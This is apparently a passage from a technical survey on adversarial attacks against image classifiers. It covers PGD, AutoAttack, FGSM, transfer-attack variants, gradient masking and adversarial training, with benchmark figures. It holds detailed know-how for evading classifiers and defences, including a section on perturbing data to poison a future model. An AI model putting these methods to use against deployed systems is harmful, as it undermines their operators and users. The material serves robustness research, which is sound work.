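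Extra restarts can find weaknesses that extra steps miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack used 100 steps. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and reduced accuracy to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. Few researchers have the compute for up to 100,000 gradients per image, but even a few restarts help. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), PGD succeeded more often on vision transformers with three random starts per image, though the ranking of the models stayed the same.

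Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has had enough. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first result overstated the model's robustness. This check can miss a poor step size, because an attack that jumps back and forth over a peak in the loss will not improve however long it runs.

### Letting the attack choose its step size

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents Auto-PGD (APGD), which requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, large enough to move a pixel across the whole allowed range, and halves it when progress slows. It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step.

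The algorithm checks whether to halve its step size at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so it explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. It then returns to the best point found so far.

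The same idea fixes the one-pixel attack that was stuck between 0.4 and 0.8. The best point it has found is 0.4. Halving the step to 0.2 moves it from there to 0.6, which has the same loss. Halving the step again to 0.1 and restarting from 0.4 moves it to the peak at 0.5.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD that used fixed step sizes, on 43 models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, and changing the loss function made a larger difference. The most consistently successful fixed-step version reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, while APGD reduced it to 54.00%.

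Cross-entropy causes trouble when a network is extremely confident. Suppose that its scores before the softmax are 10, 8 and 4, and that someone multiplies them all by 100. Every prediction stays the same, but the probability of the second class falls to about $e^{-200}$, too small for ordinary single-precision arithmetic to store. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and a signed attack cannot move. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

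$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals $-1/3$ both before and after the multiplication. With this loss, the average accuracy across the 43 models was 50.47% for the most successful fixed version of PGD and 48.53% for APGD.

The choice of loss can greatly change a model's measured accuracy under attack. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy but 41.16% under APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. Dividing the network's scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

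### AutoAttack

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test with fixed settings. The first two are APGD with cross-entropy loss and APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which is run against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, also against nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and can query the model up to 5,000 times.

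An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The resulting accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under the single most successful attack, because two attacks may each fool the model on a different half of the images. Testing an image that resists all four attacks takes 1,900 gradient-based iterations as well as the 5,000 queries. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) puts the running time at five to ten times that of PGD.

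Croce and Hein applied the test to 49 defended models without random components. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

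A CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues shows why an evaluation needs different kinds of attack. FAB did not lower the defence's accuracy, while the two versions of APGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks lowered it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported. Square Attack usually does worse than the others because it has less information. When it does better, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead attackers to them.

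Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test of robustness. Passing it does not prove that a model is robust, because someone who knows how the model's defence works may still build a stronger attack.

### One step against many on the same models

The early experiments on ImageNet show most clearly what repetition adds. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16 levels. Its error rate was 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method and, after rounding, 100% under the iterative least-likely-class method. An undefended network of this kind misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so FGSM added roughly 43 percentage points.

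Those figures mix two changes, because the last method also has a different goal. The same paper allows a cleaner comparison between taking one step towards the least likely class and taking many. The table gives the percentage of images that two networks still classified correctly, one trained normally and the other trained on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples.

| Network | Attack | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
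|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | One step | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Normally trained | Many steps | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Trained on one-step examples | One step | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Trained on one-step examples | Many steps | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

On the normally trained network, a larger budget hardly helped the one-step attack, and going from 8 to 16 levels made it slightly worse. The repeated attack benefited much more, so the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points at 2 levels to almost 29 at 16. This would be expected if the linear approximation fails further from the image.

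The networks that Mądry and colleagues tested were much harder to fool because the team had trained them on PGD examples. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0 | 98.8 |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6 |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2 |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8 |
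| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4 |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8 |

FGSM found about a third of the additional errors that the strongest attack found on MNIST, and three-quarters of them on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on networks from the same paper and measured robust accuracies of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10. These are only slightly below the PGD figures, which supports the conjecture that other attacks would find few further errors on these networks. However, Square Attack alone lowered the MNIST network's accuracy about two points further than either version of APGD did, so that network's gradients were not fully reliable.

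### Measurements on current models

Single-step attacks still understate how vulnerable undefended classifiers are. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 with a large budget of 0.1, about 25 pixel levels. Accuracy fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and to 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. Evans and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, and its accuracy was 18.72% under FGSM and zero under PGD.

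Evans and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 80.00% on clean images, 46.78% under FGSM and 5.12% under PGD. Their default budgets were 0.01 for FGSM and 2/255 (about 0.008) for five-step PGD, so PGD seems to have done far more damage with a slightly smaller budget. Mismatched budgets can exaggerate the benefit of repetition. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) ran FGSM at 8/255 but PGD at 0.1, more than three times as much, so a gap between those results cannot be attributed to the number of steps.

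Modern robust training has made large models much harder to attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists ImageNet classifiers that had trained on three-step PGD examples, with results for a budget of 4/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
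| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at this budget in 2020 kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than half of Swin-L's result. For the newer models, a long PGD run overestimates accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points compared with AutoAttack, a much smaller error than for the defences that failed in 2020.

Vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written class names, have almost no resistance to attacks without a defence. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 was at most 0.08% on each of 14 datasets. Two models fine-tuned to resist attacks, TeCoA and PMG-AFT, averaged 16.57% and 17.00%. A third, TGA-ZSR, averaged 0.02%, no better than ordinary CLIP.

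The strongest repeated attack varies across these models. In a test at 2/255, *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that PGD succeeded more often than APGD on an undefended model (89.68% against 85.45%) but less often on a model with the FARE defence (63.35% against 68.64%).

Some studies of vision-language models run only part of AutoAttack. *AGFT* (2026) and *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) both use the two APGD attacks and leave out FAB and Square Attack, the second paper partly to limit computation. This would hardly matter on a network like Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, where APGD alone comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the full test. But on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, the stronger APGD attack alone left 32.34% accuracy and the full test only 18.50%,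 so leaving out Square Attack could have made the model look much more robust than it was. "AutoAttack" figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable unless the studies ran the same parts.

### Why passing an FGSM test is weak evidence

An adversarial example proves that a model fails on that image within that budget, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust there, because another attack may succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can leave that bound far above it.

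Testing a network only with one-step attacks can greatly overstate its robustness. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels, it classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images correctly, compared with 77.6% of clean ones. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% when the attack took many steps towards the same target as the one-step attack. Under the basic iterative method it scored 23.2%, slightly worse than the 25.9% of a normally trained network. One-step training can cause gradient masking, in which a one-step attack fails even though adversarial examples remain close to the original image.

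When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network scored 87.0% on adversarial images with a perturbation of 16 levels but only 76.6% on clean ones. Because FGSM computes its step from the correct label, the network could learn to recognise that label from the perturbation. The researchers advised against testing robustness with single-step methods that use the correct label.

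Mądry and colleagues found another warning sign in work by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the labels, so the reported accuracy could only reflect a failure of the attack.

This kind of testing is still used. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Chowdhury (2025) retrained convolutional networks for four datasets on clean and FGSM images, then used FGSM again to measure the improvement. The networks may have become more robust, but this test cannot distinguish them from the network that fell to 1.5%.

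Multi-step attacks alone are not enough when a defence interferes with gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on gradient masking, and showed how to get around it. It also described typical signs of gradient masking. Other researchers later began to treat the absence of five such signs as proof that a defence was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs do not cover every case.

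Carlini, Goodfellow, Kurakin, Mądry and colleagues wrote that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack" for measuring robustness. They recommended designing attacks for the particular defence and adding some that need no gradients. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* follows part of this advice by testing against PGD, AutoAttack and a version of PGD whose objective includes the paper's own test-time defence.

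### Where a single step is still useful

FGSM is a quick way to show that a model is vulnerable. If a single gradient cuts a ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%, that is enough to conclude that the model lacks robustness at that budget. A stronger attack is needed only to find out how much further accuracy can fall, or to support a claim that the model is safe.

The single-step attack is also a good check on the other attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to confirm that repeated attacks beat single-step ones and that a larger budget makes an attack succeed more often. If FGSM beats PGD at the same budget, the likely causes are a bad step size, a programming error or gradient masking. Adding FGSM for this comparison takes only one extra gradient per image.

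For small budgets, FGSM may come close to the best attack. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable choice for training and testing. How small the budget must be depends on the model. On the normally trained Inception v3, a single step was already 7.5 points behind at 2 levels.

FGSM can work better than repeated steps when the attacker has no access to the target's gradients. Kurakin and colleagues found that its adversarial examples carried over to other ImageNet networks more often than those of either repeated method, possibly because repeated steps fit the details of one network too closely.

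## Attacking a model through a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker perturbs an image using the surrogate's input gradient, without needing trial queries to the target, and then checks whether the target now mislabels the image.

Researchers measure success in two ways. Kurakin and colleagues take only the images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and report the share that also fool the target. Most later papers report the share of all perturbed images that fool the target, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. The two rates can be quite different for the same attack.

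### How much the two gradients must agree

Let $h$ be the surrogate's input gradient and $g$ the target's. The attacker adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$ to the image, and to first order the target's loss changes by

$$\epsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i)=\epsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{same sign}}|g_i|-\sum_{\text{opposite sign}}|g_i|\Big).$$

The perturbation raises the target's loss at each pixel where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. If all entries of $g$ have the same size and a share $p$ of the signs agree, the loss rises by $(2p-1)\,\epsilon\|g\|_1$. This equals the full gain of a direct attack at $p=1$ and falls to zero at $p=0.5$.

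In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a direct signed step of 8/255 moved the score by 0.96. If the substitute's gradient signs match the target's on 55% of the inputs, the step still moves the score by 0.096, more than five times the typical effect of random signs. About 76% of the signs must match to cancel a score of 0.5. Far less agreement is needed for larger images. For a single linear unit with 150,528 inputs and weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, a direct step moves the score by about 12, so 52% agreement is enough to move it by about 0.5. An attack can therefore transfer even when the two gradients agree in sign only slightly more often than chance.

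When the entries of $g$ differ in size, agreement matters most where the target's gradient is large. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the same two factors as in the formula: how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's and how large the target's input gradients are. It connects gradient size to the target model's complexity.

### Why extra steps can make transfer worse

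Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer among four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. When each pixel value could change by at most 16 levels, the transfer rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for the basic iterative method, and 9% to 15% for the iterative least-likely-class method.

The counting method exaggerates the first of these gaps. When the researchers counted all perturbed images, the target's error rate was 45% to 55% under FGSM and 40% to 51% under the basic iterative method. FGSM fooled the surrogate less often, so the FGSM images that passed the filter were probably the easiest to misclassify.

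Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided this problem by using 1,000 images that every tested network classified correctly and measuring success over all of them. Their four undefended networks form 12 pairs of surrogate and target, and one FGSM step beat ten plain steps in ten of those pairs. The advantage was not always large. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, for example, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of the images and ten plain steps on 22.8%.

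The usual explanation, which Kurakin and colleagues suggested but did not test, is that the repeated steps overfit to the surrogate. The two-pixel loss from the previous section, $a+0.5b-2ab$, shows how this could happen. Suppose that this is the surrogate's loss and that the target's is $a+0.5b$, so that both have the same gradient at the original image. A single step goes to $a=b=1$, which raises the target's loss by 1.5 even though it lowers the surrogate's. Repeated steps on the surrogate end at $a=1$, $b=-1$, as before, because of the $-2ab$ term. The target's loss lacks that term, so it rises by only 0.5.

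Dong and colleagues compared optimizing a perturbation on a surrogate with training a network. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the unseen target to the test data. As they increased the number of plain steps from one to ten, the attack's success against unseen networks gradually fell, as expected if the perturbation were overfitting to the surrogate.

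Perturbation size may also contribute. Dong and colleagues took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel reached the limit only if every step went the same way. If three steps went the other way, it would end at 40% of the limit. FGSM always uses the whole budget. Dong and colleagues noted that a greater Euclidean length might help perturbations transfer.

### Steadier directions

If overfitting is the problem, methods that help networks generalise may help perturbations too. Dong and colleagues added momentum to the repeated attack and called the result MI-FGSM. Writing $h(x)$ for the surrogate's input gradient at image $x$, the rule is

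$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{h(x_t)}{\|h(x_t)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\}.$$

The division keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the running total $m$. The best value of $\mu$ was about 1, which adds up all the gradients so far. A pixel then changes direction only when the new gradient outweighs the accumulated ones. At a budget of 16, the success rate for attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 was 48.8%, compared with 22.8% for plain steps, and for those transferred to ResNet-152 it was 35.6%, compared with 16.2%. Against three networks trained to resist transferred perturbations, the success rate was still at most 15.2%.

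*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) introduced NI-FGSM, which computes the gradient at $x_t+\alpha\mu m_t$, roughly where momentum is about to carry the image, so that it can correct the direction early. As written, the formula gives a negligible shift, because dividing by the L1 norm leaves entries of $m$ that average about one over the number of inputs. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead gives a shift of useful size. At a budget of 16, NI-FGSM computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 52.6% of images, compared with 20.7% for plain repeated steps and 17.3% for PGD.

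Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also sampled gradients around the current image. At each step, their VMI-FGSM adds random noise $r_i$ to the image 20 times, with every entry between $-1.5\epsilon$ and $1.5\epsilon$, and computes

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}h(x+r_i)-h(x).$$

This "gradient variance" is the average gradient nearby minus the gradient at the point itself. The next step replaces $h(x_t)$ in the momentum rule with $h(x_t)+V(x_{t-1})$, which moves the gradient towards the neighbourhood average and smooths out features of the loss that exist only at one point. For adversarial examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, with a budget of 16, success rose from 43.6% with momentum alone to 71.7%. Each step requires 21 gradients instead of one.

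### Varying the image

Another way to prevent overfitting is to vary the training data. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, transformed the image at random before computing each gradient. Their method, DI, leaves the image unchanged half the time. Otherwise it enlarges the image from 299 pixels per side to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330. If $R$ is this random operation, the attack uses $\nabla_x J(R(x_t),y)$ in place of $h(x_t)$. The perturbation therefore has to work at slightly different sizes and positions. For attacks computed on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4 with a budget of 15, adding DI to momentum raised the success rate from 36.6% to 63.9%.

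Lin and colleagues' scale-invariant method, SI, changes brightness rather than size. It averages the gradients of five copies of the image, whose pixel values they divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\nabla_x J\big(x_t/2^i,\,y\big).$$

They justified this by showing that the average loss hardly changes when pixel values are multiplied by anything from 0.1 to 1.3, though the darkest copy, scaled by 1/16, falls just below that range. With a budget of 16, adding SI to the look-ahead attack raised its success rate from 52.6% to 76.0% when adversarial images made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4.

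Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted perturbations that would work on shifted copies of an image. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted picture, so one gradient can stand in for all of them. The attacker shifts that gradient 225 ways and takes a weighted average, which is the same as blurring it with a kernel $W$. The one-step version is

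$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W*h(x)\big),$$

where $*$ denotes convolution. This method, TI, was meant for defended networks, which seem to rely on different parts of the picture from ordinary ones. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, blurring raised FGSM's average success against eight defences from 11.8% to 24.8%.

### Several surrogates at once

A perturbation that fools several models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The 2017 momentum paper compared combining surrogates by averaging their losses, their probabilities, or their scores before the softmax. Averaging the scores, $l(x)=\sum_k w_k\,l_k(x)$, and computing the usual loss on the result worked best.

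Dong and colleagues used Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 together as surrogates, with a budget of 16. The momentum attack fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% using the best single surrogate. Plain repeated steps fooled it on 72.1% and FGSM on 45.7%. Plain steps also beat FGSM when they held out each of the other three networks in turn. This reversal is good evidence for the overfitting account, since extra steps do less harm when the perturbation must fit several models.

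Transfer also depends on how the surrogate was trained. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that one-step attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transferred less well, even to undefended targets. It attributes this to the training making the attack's linear approximation less accurate.

### Which gains survive a common test

Results from separate papers are hard to compare. The same momentum attack from Inception v3 to Inception v4 scored 48.8%, 43.6% and 36.6% in three of the papers above, which used different images and slightly different settings. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) therefore tested more than a hundred attacks under shared conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps for repeated attacks and, in most tests, ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

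The table averages their misclassification rates over targets that the attacker had not used as surrogates. DI, TI and SI all include momentum.

| Attack | Three convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| Plain repeated steps | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| Momentum (MI) | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Look-ahead (NI) | 54.9 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
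| Variance tuning (VMI) | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| Random resizing (DI) | 64.8 | 40.5 | 38.1 |
| Smoothing over shifts (TI) | 47.9 | 18.5 | 37.7 |
| Scaled copies (SI) | 62.2 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Momentum, four convolutional surrogates | – | 54.4 | 50.4 |

FGSM still transfers better than plain repeated steps. Repeated steps with momentum transfer better than FGSM, but only by about four points on convolutional networks, much less than the 2017 results suggested. Adding look-ahead to momentum helps little. Smoothing helps against defences but slightly hurts elsewhere. Random resizing, scaled copies and variance tuning still give large gains, especially on transformers.

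However, the benchmark fixes the number of steps but lets the number of gradients per step vary. On convolutional networks, random resizing nearly matches variance tuning while computing one gradient per step instead of 21, so it is the better choice for an attacker with little compute.

Newer attacks are not always better. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9% over all 13 models in the benchmark, including the surrogate, while the older VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that DI outperforms all the similar attacks that followed it, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, many later transformation attacks beat DI. The disagreement may come from how much computation each comparison allowed, because many later methods average gradients over several transformed copies per step.

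Attacks built on a convolutional surrogate used to lose most of their success rate when moved to a transformer, but this is no longer always so. OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, averaged a success rate of 98.7% on three convolutional networks and 94.8% on four transformers. Attacks can also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. TGR, which damps extreme gradients inside a vision transformer, averaged about 69% both on convolutional targets and on other transformers.

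Defended targets remain harder to attack. The adversarially trained model's error rate stayed between 39.7% and 41.9% under every single-surrogate attack in the table, so much of that error probably comes from images it would misclassify anyway. Changing the surrogate raised the error rate more than changing the attack steps did. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its input gradients closer to those of the data distribution, raised it to 70.8%. *TransferBench*, which tested attacks with several surrogates in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, found that existing methods did not carry over to its harder combinations of surrogate and target.

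### Aiming for a chosen class

In all these figures, any wrong label counts as a success. Making an unseen model output one particular label is much harder, because the perturbation must point towards the same class in both models, not just away from the correct one. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team reported that targeted attacks built on a single model lowered other models' accuracy but almost never produced the intended label.

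Progress since then has been uneven. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which targets many local regions of the image at once, raised average success against three transformers from 0.6–2.8% to 1.0–7.7%, depending on the setting. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which allowed 300 steps, it reached 23.0% on a standard vision transformer. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, reached 41.5% on the same model and 84.3% on Swin, another transformer. Both methods reached only 0.2% against the adversarially trained model.

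### Perturbing data for a model that does not exist yet

A poisoner cannot test perturbations on the victim's future model and may not know whether it will be a convolutional network or a transformer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* applies its analysis to both poisoning and test-time attacks, so a poisoner also has reason to choose surrogates whose gradients are likely to align with the victim's. Computation is less of an obstacle because the poisoner can calculate hundreds of gradients for each image in advance.

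An attacker who wants altered images to pass inspection may need a smaller budget than the 16 levels used in the benchmark results above. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 levels to 16, the number of examples that transferred between two copies of Inception v3 grew by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%. An attacker who tests a faint perturbation only on the surrogate could therefore badly overestimate its effect on the victim.

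Transfer rates are also measured on models that never trained on the perturbed images, whereas a poisoned model is trained on them. It may learn to respond to a perturbation that would not have fooled it before, or it may learn to classify the perturbed images correctly.

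## Training on one-step examples and its sudden failure

Adversarial training attacks a network throughout its training and uses the altered images as training data. FGSM adds little computation because each altered image requires only one more gradient. But a network can learn to defeat the single step without becoming robust to other changes of the same size.

### The min-max objective and the one-step shortcut

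Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image. For weights $\theta$, images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a budget $\epsilon$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The training program approximates the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, by running an attack. It then holds the resulting perturbations fixed and updates the weights as usual. Seven-step PGD adds seven forward and backward passes to each update, while FGSM adds one. An epoch, or full pass through the data, therefore takes about eight times as much computation with PGD as in ordinary training, and about twice as much with FGSM.

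For two-class logistic regression, where a signed step gives the exact worst case, adversarial training minimises the average of

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big).$$

This resembles the common practice of adding a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that here the penalty is inside the loss function rather than added to it, so its effect fades once the classifier gets an image right by a wide margin.

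For deep networks, they gave equal weight to clean and perturbed images:

$$\tfrac12 J(x,y)+\tfrac12 J\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\,y\big).$$

The training program recomputed the perturbations as the weights changed. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, training on the perturbed images reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs.

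Training with random noise did not have the same effect. A network trained with a random change of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%. The direction of the perturbations therefore mattered, not just their size. However, the researchers tested the network trained on FGSM examples only with single-step attacks, so the 17.9% figure is weak evidence of robustness.

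### Label leaking

The first clear sign of trouble came when Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with FGSM and it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The gap was about 10 percentage points for perturbations of 2 pixel levels and 12 points for 8 levels. They called this label leaking because the perturbation can reveal the correct label.

A linear classifier with several classes shows how this could happen. If $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the predicted probability, the input gradient is

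$$\nabla_x J=\sum_k p_k w_k-w_y .$$

Only the weight vector of the correct class $y$ has a negative coefficient, $p_y-1$. This coefficient is close to $-1$ when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, so the perturbation carries the most information about the label on the images the classifier gets wrong. A network that learned to recognise the pattern could correct some of those mistakes.

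Kurakin and colleagues counted a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not. They re-examined the 2014 MNIST network and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused. On ImageNet, the effect disappeared when they used several steps or computed the perturbation without the true label. One fix they suggested was to use the network's predicted label instead.

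*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation, reporting label leaking even when the adversarial images were generated without the true labels. It suggests that, after one-step training, the gradient at a slightly perturbed image can point against the gradient at the clean image. A step along the clean gradient then lowers the loss, so accuracy rises without the network recognising a label. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, but the second is a mild form of a more general problem.

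### Gradient masking

A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways. Its loss can stay low throughout the allowed region, which is real robustness, or its loss surface can bend so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless point. The one-step objective does not distinguish these cases. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* shows that this objective has a "degenerate global minimum", where a linear approximation no longer reliably predicts the loss.

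This explains why the ImageNet network in the earlier comparison withstood one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also attributes the apparent robustness from one-step training mainly to gradient masking.

Starting from a random point can get around the bend. The attack R+FGSM, from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, spends part of the budget on random signs and the rest on a signed gradient step. With an even split,

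$$x'=x+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(r),\qquad x''=x'+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x',y)\big),$$

where $r$ is random noise. The attack still needs only one gradient, but computes it away from the clean image, where the gradient may be misleading.

The paper's main defence also trains on perturbations computed on other, fixed models. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss surface. ImageNet networks trained this way better resisted perturbations transferred from unseen models. This is a narrower kind of robustness than resistance to an attacker who has the network's own gradients.

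### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived one-step training with a different random start. They drew each pixel's initial change uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, took one signed step and clipped the resulting change to that same range. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\epsilon = 8/255$ against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

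| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

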